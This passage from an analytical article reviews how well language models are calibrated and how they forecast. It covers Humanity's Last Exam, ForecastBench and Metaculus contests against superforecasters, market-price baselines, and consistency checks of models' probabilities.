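| o1 | April 2025 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 11.5% | 71 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
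| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |

Calibration errors fell from over 80 points to between 38 and 51, but much of the drop could come from higher accuracy. If a model reports 95% confidence in every answer, its calibration error falls from 90 points to 45 when its accuracy rises from 5% to 50%, even though its reported confidence hasn't changed.

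The last column is a rough check on whether models have become much more cautious. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than its calibration error, so the sum of the two is a ceiling on its average confidence. If models had become much more cautious, this ceiling should have fallen. For the Claude Opus models, it stayed between 80% and 83% while accuracy tripled. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, accuracy rose by 25 points and calibration error fell by 21, which is about what one would expect if stated confidence had hardly changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered almost twice as many questions correctly as GPT-5, with about the same calibration error.

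Much better calibration is possible at this level of accuracy. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, as updated in September 2026, the first-place model had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The second-place model had an accuracy of 46.5%, nearly the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, but a calibration error of only 20, so its average confidence can't have been much higher than 66%.

The exam probably exaggerates how overconfident models are in general. The organizers accepted exact-answer questions only if several leading models had failed them, and anyone would look overconfident on questions chosen because they got them wrong. The organizers didn't use newer models to screen questions, so some of those models' improvement may come from that difference.

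Some of the official answers were also wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) rechecked and corrected the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error dropped from 56 to 49 on the full exam. On the questions that needed revision, it dropped from 74 to 45, while accuracy rose from 19% to 49%. The model had often been marked wrong for confident answers that were correct.

The newest models do so well on the exam that it is becoming less useful as a test of overconfidence. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had correctly answered 80.2% of HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Even if it had claimed to be certain of every answer, its calibration error would have been only about 20 points.

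Reports on late-2026 models often give a hallucination rate instead of a measure of calibration. The Next Web (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is good news for users, but a hallucination rate counts false statements and doesn't show whether answers given with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time.

Tests that let a model abstain come closer to measuring calibration, because deciding when to answer requires some estimate of whether the answer is right. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have abstained. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar trade-off. The model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones,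 for a slightly lower net score.

### Easy and hard questions

Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% right. Their overconfidence was concentrated on harder material, such as logic puzzles from law school admission tests, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident. People show the same pattern, as clinical psychologists did in Oskamp's 1962 experiment.

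One explanation is that confidence falls as questions get harder, but by less than accuracy does. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% on easy questions to 45% on hard ones, while confidence falls only from 85% to 65%. The test-taker is then underconfident by 10 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 20 on the hard ones.

Logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also designed a test in which they could vary difficulty alone. They told a model a person's sex and current age and asked it to guess the person's age at death. The model then gave the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables provided the correct probabilities. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%,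 but the true probability was 92.0%.

The five reasoning models did far better on this test than the six ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. When questions were 10 points harder, the reasoning models' overconfidence grew by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 7.3 for the chat models. Claude 3 Haiku's grew by 10 points, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

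The chat models included older and smaller systems, so reasoning may not explain all of the difference. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by running GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. Some reasoning seems to help, but adding more doesn't always improve the score.

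Calibration can be almost perfect when the answer is in the text the model is given. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) had two leading models extract facts from police reports of car crashes and compared their probabilities with human labels. One had a calibration error of only 0.0027. The other model and a specialized system had errors between 0.02 and 0.03 on the same task, so calibration still depended on the model.

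Overconfidence on hard questions matters more if it spreads to users. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment that 1,364 people completed. Seeing a model's answers together with its stated confidence appeared to raise participants' own confidence substantially.

### Are models better calibrated than experts?

In early 2025, the top human teams were still more accurate and better calibrated than models on at least one test. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on quiz questions that reveal one clue at a time, so each question gets easier as it goes on. Its scoring penalizes a model most for being confidently wrong while few people know the answer.

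*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and two other 2024 models adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of a task less than people do. These models are now old, and the life-expectancy results suggest that reasoning models have improved at this.

ConfidenceBench, a more recent comparison, consists of 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that are impossible to know without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered each question three times. One human volunteer answered each question once, with internet access and exactly one minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, and the volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse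 than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random with 25% confidence.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues suggest that leading models can match or exceed the human baseline on tasks like these. But the baseline is one person, and a difference of 0.002 on 200 questions is far too small to mean anything. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, which was 82.7% for Gemini and 70.5% for the volunteer.

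Splitting the Brier score helps separate accuracy from confidence. The uncertainty term is 0.208 for the volunteer and 0.143 for Gemini. Subtracting their Brier scores leaves 0.103 for the volunteer and 0.040 for Gemini, which is how much each improved on giving their overall accuracy as their confidence for every answer. Gemini had less room to improve because it got more answers right, but the volunteer's gain was also larger as a share of the uncertainty term, at about 50% compared with 28% for Gemini. (The volunteer's accuracy in the four categories averages 66%, not 70.5%, and using that figure would make the difference larger.) So the volunteer's confidence was a better guide to which answers were right, and Gemini matched the volunteer's Brier score by getting more answers right.

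How testers measure confidence can also affect the comparison. People can only state their confidence, while a model's can also be measured from its token probabilities. Michael and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar calibration errors for GPT-4o and two Llama models, with stated confidence often slightly better.

Token probabilities become hard to interpret once a model reasons in writing. If it has just written "the answer should be C", it will almost certainly write C next, however doubtful the reasoning was. A model's stated confidence can depend on how it is prompted. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, telling a model to answer as an expert or a layperson changed its stated confidence but not its accuracy. Asking for the confidence first and the answer in a separate prompt significantly reduced overconfidence.

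The claim that models are better calibrated than experts mostly relies on comparing scores from different tasks. Reasoning models had an average calibration gap of 3.7 points on life expectancy, close to the 3 to 5 points of the Weather Bureau's rain forecasters, and the best result on crash reports is much better than either. But life expectancy follows published tables, and a crash report usually contains the answer, while the forecasters had to predict tomorrow's weather. On Humanity's Last Exam, models were off by 20 to 50 points in 2026, and nobody has published a comparable score for the specialists who wrote the questions. Those specialists might well be overconfident too, especially outside their own subjects.

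## Have models matched the best human forecasters?

Forecasting real events is the only test in this field on which researchers have repeatedly compared models with elite humans over several years. The humans clearly won in 2024 and the first half of 2025. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems had matched them in the two main comparisons, ForecastBench and a series of contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus, but neither shows that AI is ahead.

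### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench asks about events that haven't happened yet, so models can't have seen the answers in training, as the research group Epoch AI points out. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events such as elections. With each market question, forecasters see the market's price, in effect the crowd's probability, from ten days before their forecast is due.

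The superforecaster scores come from 39 people who made their forecasts in July 2024. In that first comparison, the superforecasters' median forecast came first and the public's median forecast came second, ahead of every model, even though the best models had seen the market prices. Dominus (2026), writing under a pseudonym in *The Copier Line*, calculated from the benchmark's data that the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 on the 57 market questions that have since resolved, compared with 0.1003 for the market.

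Newer models answer different questions, which may be easier or harder, so ForecastBench subtracts a question's difficulty from the forecaster's squared error. For market questions, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast is due. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the market's squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% has a squared error of 0.01 and an adjusted score of −0.03. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters' average adjusted score is 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173.

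Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them. If the same models make larger errors in one round than in another, it treats that round's questions as harder. But a model's knowledge goes out of date, which can make new questions look harder than they are, so ForecastBench stops using a model for these estimates a year after its training data end.

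The published score is the Brier Index. On market questions it is:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + average difficulty))

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. In August 2026 the average difficulty of market questions was 0.0769, which gave the superforecasters an index of 75.6. This average changes as more questions resolve, so index values from different dates aren't comparable. The overall score is the average of the market and dataset scores, so the superforecasters' 57 market questions together count as much as their 521 dataset questions.

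### The 2026 results

AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The superforecasters still narrowly held first place. The best AI system was from Cassi AI. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would trail them by at least the observed margin 41% of the time by chance (p = 0.41). For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest human lead.

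On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters. In April, the superforecasters still led the nearest AI system on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By August, Cassi's system was ahead by 76.6 to 75.6. That lead could easily be luck, because the 95% intervals for the two adjusted scores largely overlap. Dominus put the adjusted score of Cassi's system at −0.0220, with an interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055, while the superforecasters' interval ran from −0.0354 to −0.0016.

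The evidence that AI is ahead is stronger for dataset questions. In July, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only these questions. Systems appear there after about ten days, compared with 50 on the main leaderboard, so the rankings could still change.

In the autumn, the overall scores of superforecasters and the best specialized AI systems were still close, at 68.9 and 68.8 respectively (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Both are far from perfect foresight. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't.

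The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have come out by early December. The blogger Scott Alexander talked to people at the institute before publishing *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) on November 19, but he still relied on the July report for ForecastBench.

### Ten bots against ten professionals

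Metaculus compares humans and AI systems on the same questions at the same time. In its spring 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the platform answered 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots, which are AI systems that submit forecasts automatically, answered during the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the bot team by ranking the bots on 198 other questions and taking the top ten.

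For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. If the event happens, the bot team scores 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the professionals' probability. If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities of "no" instead. Equal forecasts score 0. Suppose the bots' forecast is 60% and the professionals' is 80%. The bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.80) = −29 if the event happens and 100 × ln(0.40/0.20) = +69 if it doesn't.

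| Season | Bots' average score per question | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (estimated from the p-value) |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer figure with a p-value of 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about 94% of contests. But the interval is wide, and either team could really be ahead by several points.

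The large improvement came between the middle of 2025 and early 2026, when there were no contests in the series. The earlier trend is less clear. The bots' score dropped from −8.9 to −20.03 in half a year, but the intervals overlap, and the mix of questions may have changed, since Metaculus adapted its standard prompt to numeric and multiple-choice questions in early 2025.

The professionals still do better individually. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot. In summer, four of the ten did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. The teams may have tied anyway because the professionals had already seen each other's forecasts, so combining them added little, while the bots worked separately and had more to gain. Luck also affects individual rankings more than team scores.

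AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about fifty questions per season. According to Astral Codex Ten, humans took the top two places in the latest cup completed by July 2026, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. On August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares these to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests, even though de Neufville works with Preseen and might be expected to give them more weight.

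### Is the comparison fair?

Good Judgment argues that ForecastBench understates how well these forecasters can do. In 2024 they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, discuss their reasoning and revise their forecasts as news comes in. Experiments from the original forecasting tournaments found that teams beat individuals. A new panel under the same conditions as in 2024 would provide newer data but wouldn't address this objection.

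The Metaculus contests partly answer this objection, because Metaculus recruits professionals anew for each contest and lets them talk to each other. In July, Good Judgment itself praised Metaculus for keeping its human scores up to date and pointed out that the professionals had won by a large margin. But that was before Wilson (2026) published the spring results in September, in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Each question closes after three days, though, so the contests don't test everything superforecasters do for clients, such as revising a forecast over several months.

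Another objection is that ForecastBench tests hundreds of AI systems, and some will look good by luck. If fifty systems were all slightly worse than the superforecasters, the luckiest of them might still come out ahead. Metaculus avoids this problem by using separate questions to choose its bot team. Cassi's system also came sixth among 173 bots in the spring tournament, so its high rank on ForecastBench is unlikely to be pure luck.

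Many of the questions suit machines. A dataset question usually requires looking up a long series of figures and working out how often similar changes occurred in the past. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that this may favor AI, and regards market questions as the better test of human-like skill. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are similar to dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations for which there is little data, and that in its own work it hasn't found a model that equals the superforecasters. It acknowledges that the sample is small. Good Judgment also sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

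De Neufville doubts that judgment matters as much as people think. On this view, human forecasters often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long. An AI agent can do in half an hour what would take a person a week. For one Metaculus Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The ability to do this research is a real advantage in forecasting, so a test that rewards it isn't necessarily unfair, but it helps less when there is nothing to look up.

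A commenter complained that the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 update compared one model with the median of a crowd. This matters less now, because many of the leading systems also combine forecasts from several models. In the Metaculus contests, both sides are teams of ten.

### Can anyone beat the market price?

Forecasters see a market price and can do fairly well by copying it. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. If the leading systems do the same, their scores on market questions reflect the markets' accuracy more than the models' own skill.

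Dominus tested this in August 2026 with 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. Of 527 entries with enough data, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day forecasts were due. According to the article's method section, the forecasters were shown a price from ten days earlier, though the article elsewhere describes the due-date price as the one they saw. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the older one.

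A comparison with the older price is therefore a fairer test of whether a system added anything to the information in its prompt. Copying that price every time would give a Brier Index of about 70.9. Even by this easier standard, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries, or about three quarters, did no better than copying the price.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters did better, at about 5.7 and 4.7 index points above the copying score, and their 95% intervals put both ahead of even the newer price. But in 527 tests, a few entries will seem to beat the market by chance. After a standard correction for this, no entry demonstrably beat the market. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which drew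 attention for topping a leaderboard that used many of the same results.

A system whose forecast is close to the market price may have copied that price, looked up a more recent one, or reached the same number independently. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their written reasoning.

Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had an easier set of questions. Forecasters generally do best relative to the market when the price is near 50%, so a set with many such questions could overstate their skill. Correcting for the mix of questions changed the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The old panel's market score is therefore less likely to be misleading, but this check doesn't show how the same people would do in 2026.

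The Financial Times compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters have predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. Harford writes that AI was neither better nor worse than the market. According to Good Judgment, the AI system's written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, the market gave it a little over 90% and the AI system at one point gave it less than 90%. The superforecasters were right, but this is weak evidence of greater skill, because raising a forecast from 92% to 100% for an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.0064.

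### Specialized systems and bare models

Most of the systems that have matched top human forecasters use scaffolding, a program around the model that organizes its work, rather than simply asking a chatbot for a probability. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and filters the results for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and gives the final probability.

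On ForecastBench, models without special tuning do much worse than the best specialized systems. In Harford's figures, they scored just over 61, compared with 68.8 for the best specialized systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. The leading models in 2025, when models were found to have overtaken the public, had access to market prices. The newer figure probably comes from a separate leaderboard where models don't see those prices, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

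Models that can't look up the news score much higher when they are given the market price. ForecastBench gives its own models the same market questions with and without the price. Dominus found that their median score was 51.5 without it, barely better than the 50 they would get by always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, still below the score for copying the price. The low scores partly reflect missing information and not just poor judgment.

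Metaculus runs simple bots that give a model a news search and a prompt of about thirty lines, then combine five of its forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, the best of these bots came second out of 96. By spring 2026, the best came 18th out of 173. Metaculus concludes that newer models make better use of scaffolding. The choice of model and its settings still matter. In each of eight pairs of these simple bots, the version with more reasoning beat the standard one. With GPT-5.1, for instance, the version with more reasoning averaged 11.3 and the standard one 4.6, on a scale where 0 is the average bot.

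Adding more forecasts doesn't always help, because the median of a large group is only useful if enough of its members are good forecasters. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the top ten's −0.26.

Alexander estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized systems. Metaculus had earlier estimated nine months. Both estimates are rough, but a company that buys access to a leading model may not get the accuracy of the best forecasting system.

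Even the specialized systems have mainly been tested on questions about what will happen. Decision-makers often want to know what would happen if they did something, such as how a cut in police funding would affect crime. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions like this in about late 2025, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts who talked to Alexander a year later expected AI to get better at conditional questions gradually. They wouldn't guess how it compared with the average smart person on these questions, but thought it was still behind the top superforecasters. They were working on a new test and expected better measurements within a few months.

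## Do models' probabilities agree with one another?

A consistency check doesn't depend on how events turn out, so researchers can score a model's forecasts at once, even on questions about 2028.

### How a consistency check works

The tester starts with an ordinary forecasting question, such as whether China will blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 1, 2026. A program, often another language model, then writes logically related questions:

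- Negation: will China not blockade Taiwan by then? The two probabilities should add up to 1.
- Paraphrase: the same question in other words. The probabilities should be equal.
- Conjunction: will China blockade Taiwan and US share prices fall by 10%? This can't be more probable than a blockade alone.
- Conditional: if China blockades Taiwan, will US share prices fall by 10%? If a blockade has a probability of 35% and the conditional answer is 60%, the conjunction should get 0.35 × 0.60 = 21%.

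The tester usually asks each question in a separate conversation, so the model has no access to its earlier answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the probability of the blockade and got 35%. In a separate conversation, the model gave 88% to no blockade. A trader could sell the model one contract that pays 1 if the blockade happens and another that pays 1 if it doesn't, collect 1.23 for the two, and pay out exactly 1, for a certain profit of 0.23.

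By doubling the bets, the trader could double the profit, so a useful measure has to limit their size. Andrews limits the total stake to one contract. If the trader buys or sells an amount b of each contract at price p, and the contract pays x (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the measure is:

Sure loss = the largest profit the trader can guarantee = max over b of [min over outcomes of Σ b(x − p)], with Σ|b| ≤ 1

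A negative b means selling. In the Taiwan case, the best plan is to sell half of each contract, which guarantees 0.115. With more events, the best plan is harder to see, but a computer can find it quickly by solving a linear program, a type of optimization problem. The only inputs are the model's probabilities and a list of the possible outcomes.

De Finetti's theorem guarantees that the sure loss is zero exactly when some probability distribution fits all the answers. Calculating the sure loss can therefore reveal inconsistencies that checking pairs of answers would miss. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates for one office a 40% chance of winning. Any two of these probabilities add up to 80%, which is fine, but all three add up to 120%. The linear program would find the profit from selling all three contracts.

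Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a different measure, based on a market where prices move as people trade. A trader who moves a price earns the natural logarithm of the new probability of the actual outcome divided by the old one. In the Taiwan case, the trader does best by moving the price of a blockade from 35% to 21.3% and the price of no blockade from 88% to 78.7%. If there is a blockade, the trader loses 0.50 on the first market and gains 0.57 on the second. If there isn't, the trader gains 0.19 and loses 0.11. Either way the profit is about 0.08, and this guaranteed profit is the arbitrage measure. For a negation with stated probabilities p and q, it is:

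Arbitrage = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The two measures differ for extreme probabilities. If a model gives an event and its opposite probabilities of 50% and 60%, or of 89% and 1%, the total is 10 points away from 100%. The sure loss is 0.05 for both pairs, but the arbitrage measure is 0.010 for the first and 0.057 for the second. The arbitrage measure makes more sense for rare events, since the second pair implies that the chance of the event not happening is both 11% and 1%.

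### Early results

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, compared GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4 on questions about the future. They counted an inconsistency as strong if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which for negations and paraphrases means a gap of more than 20 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo was strongly inconsistent on 52.6% of negations and 30.8% of paraphrases, and GPT-4 on 10.9% and 12.5%. For quantities that can only rise or only fall over time, such as a sports record in successive years, the rate was 42.0% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 16.0% for GPT-4. On a harder check involving conditional probabilities, GPT-4 was hardly better than GPT-3.5-turbo.

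They also found contradictions in the evaluations of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board shouldn't change who is winning. On a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), doing so changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

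In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked four models about 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and society. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern in the models' errors by a pull toward the middle of the scale. Suppose the coherent answers are 20%, 10% and 30%, so that the first two minus the third equals zero. If the model moves each answer a fifth of the way toward 50%, it gives 26%, 18% and 34%, and the result is 10 points instead of zero. In a sum with equally many added and subtracted terms, the shifts cancel. The models' errors were indeed close to zero in such sums and grew with the imbalance between added and subtracted terms. In each of the two families, the larger model was more coherent than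 the smaller one, but no model was fully coherent.

### Which checks matter

Paleka and colleagues ran ten consistency checks on forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models. A forecaster failed a check if a trader could guarantee a profit of at least 0.01 by betting against its probabilities, roughly what the trader could make if the forecaster gave an event 50% and its negation 60%. The questions came in two sets, one from forecasting platforms and one from news articles. The table shows o1-mini's failure rates and the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score across all the forecasters. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

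| Rule | Failures, platforms | Failures, news | Correlation, platforms | Correlation, news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P and "not P" add up to 1 | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A paraphrase gets the same probability | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If P implies Q, Q is at least as likely | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "P and Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "P or Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
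| P + Q = "P or Q" + "P and Q" | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "P or Q" = P + "Q but not P" | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| "P and Q" = P × "Q if P" | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P = the weighted average of "P if Q" and "P if not Q" | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

o1-mini did best on two rules that allow a range of answers, and failed about half the time on simple negations and paraphrases. That doesn't mean it was less consistent than GPT-4, because Fluri and colleagues counted only much larger gaps as failures.

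Consistency was a useful but uneven guide to accuracy. With all ten checks combined, the arbitrage measure's correlation with forecasters' Brier scores was 0.62 on platform questions and 0.49 on news questions. Part of this correlation reflects that better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on the MMLU exam questions correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so the arbitrage measure predicted accuracy only slightly better than an exam did. A second measure, which allows for the random error of a forecaster that simulates the future many times, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

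The conditional rule had the highest correlation on platform questions. Picking the best of ten checks after seeing the results exaggerates how well that check works, but the three-event version also did well on both sets, so luck probably isn't the whole explanation. The sample of forecasters was small, and all of the models are now old.

### Does more consistency make a forecaster more accurate?

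Paleka and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by generating related questions and replacing its original answers with the consistent forecasts a trader would choose. The new forecasts were more consistent on the rules they had corrected for, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

The trader's guaranteed profit means that the consistent probabilities get a better total score on the related questions whatever happens, but not necessarily a better score on each question. In the Taiwan case, replacing 35% with 21.3% gives a worse score on the original question if there is a blockade. A larger improvement on the other question makes up for this, but nobody scores a forecaster on that one. A forecaster can also pass several checks without knowing anything, since always saying 50% satisfies the checks on negations and paraphrases.

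Training for accuracy seems to help more. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for good forecasts of real outcomes, and that its arbitrage violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark fell even though the training didn't target consistency. This makes sense because probabilities that match the true frequencies are automatically consistent with one another, although consistent probabilities can still be inaccurate.

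### One conversation or many?

In October 2026, Filbry and colleagues tested whether models are more consistent when they can see their earlier answers. They built 30 scenarios from ForecastBench questions, ten for each of three rules. The first rule covered negations, the second paraphrases, and the third sets of six thresholds, such as Russia controlling at least 70%, 75%, and so on up to 95% of the Donbas region. Reaching a higher threshold can't be more probable than reaching a lower one.

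The three models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 (a smaller open model from Google) and Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5. When each question was in a separate conversation, violation rates were above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. For example, Gemini gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbas and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. When the questions came one after another in the same conversation, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10% and Gemma's to one scenario in 30. Qwen also improved markedly.

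The high rates across conversations need careful interpretation because Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, even of one point, and used a setting that adds some randomness to the answers. If a model's answer to a question varies by a few points between runs, it will break the negation and paraphrase rules most of the time. The threshold rule is also strict, because six answers give 15 pairs that could be in the wrong order.

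At least one of the paraphrases wasn't exact. One question was whether courts would block restrictions on mail-in ballots, and the other was whether courts would strike them down. Qwen gave 70% and 60%, which is reasonable because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Gemini gave 30% and 35%, even though blocking should be at least as likely as striking down.

But noise and wording can't explain gaps as large as the 23 points in the Taiwan case. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no set of beliefs that carries over between conversations. Andrews and Sarkar's stock-market experiment is consistent with this, since asking everything in one query almost removed the incoherence.

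The low rates within a conversation are also weaker evidence of consistency than they may seem, because a model that can see it has just said 35% only needs to subtract from 100. If Gemini had followed its 35% for a blockade with 65% for no blockade, the pair would have been consistent. If the question about no blockade had come first, it might have said 88% and then 12%. Both conversations would pass the check, but their probabilities of a blockade would differ by 23 points.

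### Goldstein's argument

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that contradictions between conversations follow from the way language models work. A model doesn't work out a probability and report it, but produces text that is likely to come next. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the model's uncertainty about what to say is spread over three views:

| View | Weight | A | B | A or B |
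| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent. If the model always gives the most likely answer, it gives 30% for A and 40% for B, because the first view has the most weight. But it gives only 30% for "A or B", because the other two views both give that answer and have a combined weight of 0.6. If contracts pay $100, the model will buy A for $30 and B for $40, and sell "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the model loses $40. If it instead picks answers at random according to their weights, as chatbots often do, it can give different probabilities for the same question.

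A person with the same uncertainty could average the three views and say 21%, 25% and 46%, which is coherent. Goldstein thinks a model is unlikely to do the same and become certain of the averaged answer, because training rewards models for spreading probability over many possible continuations.

This is a good description of a base model that answers immediately. It is less convincing for current systems, because a model in reasoning mode can calculate an average before it answers. Developers can also reward a model for stating the true probability, as Damani and colleagues did. Goldstein treats post-training as irrelevant to the argument, but this kind of training rewards the averaging that, according to the argument, is missing. The argument also doesn't show how large the contradictions must be, and few users would care if a model were always incoherent by a tenth of a point, even though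 it wouldn't be ideally rational.

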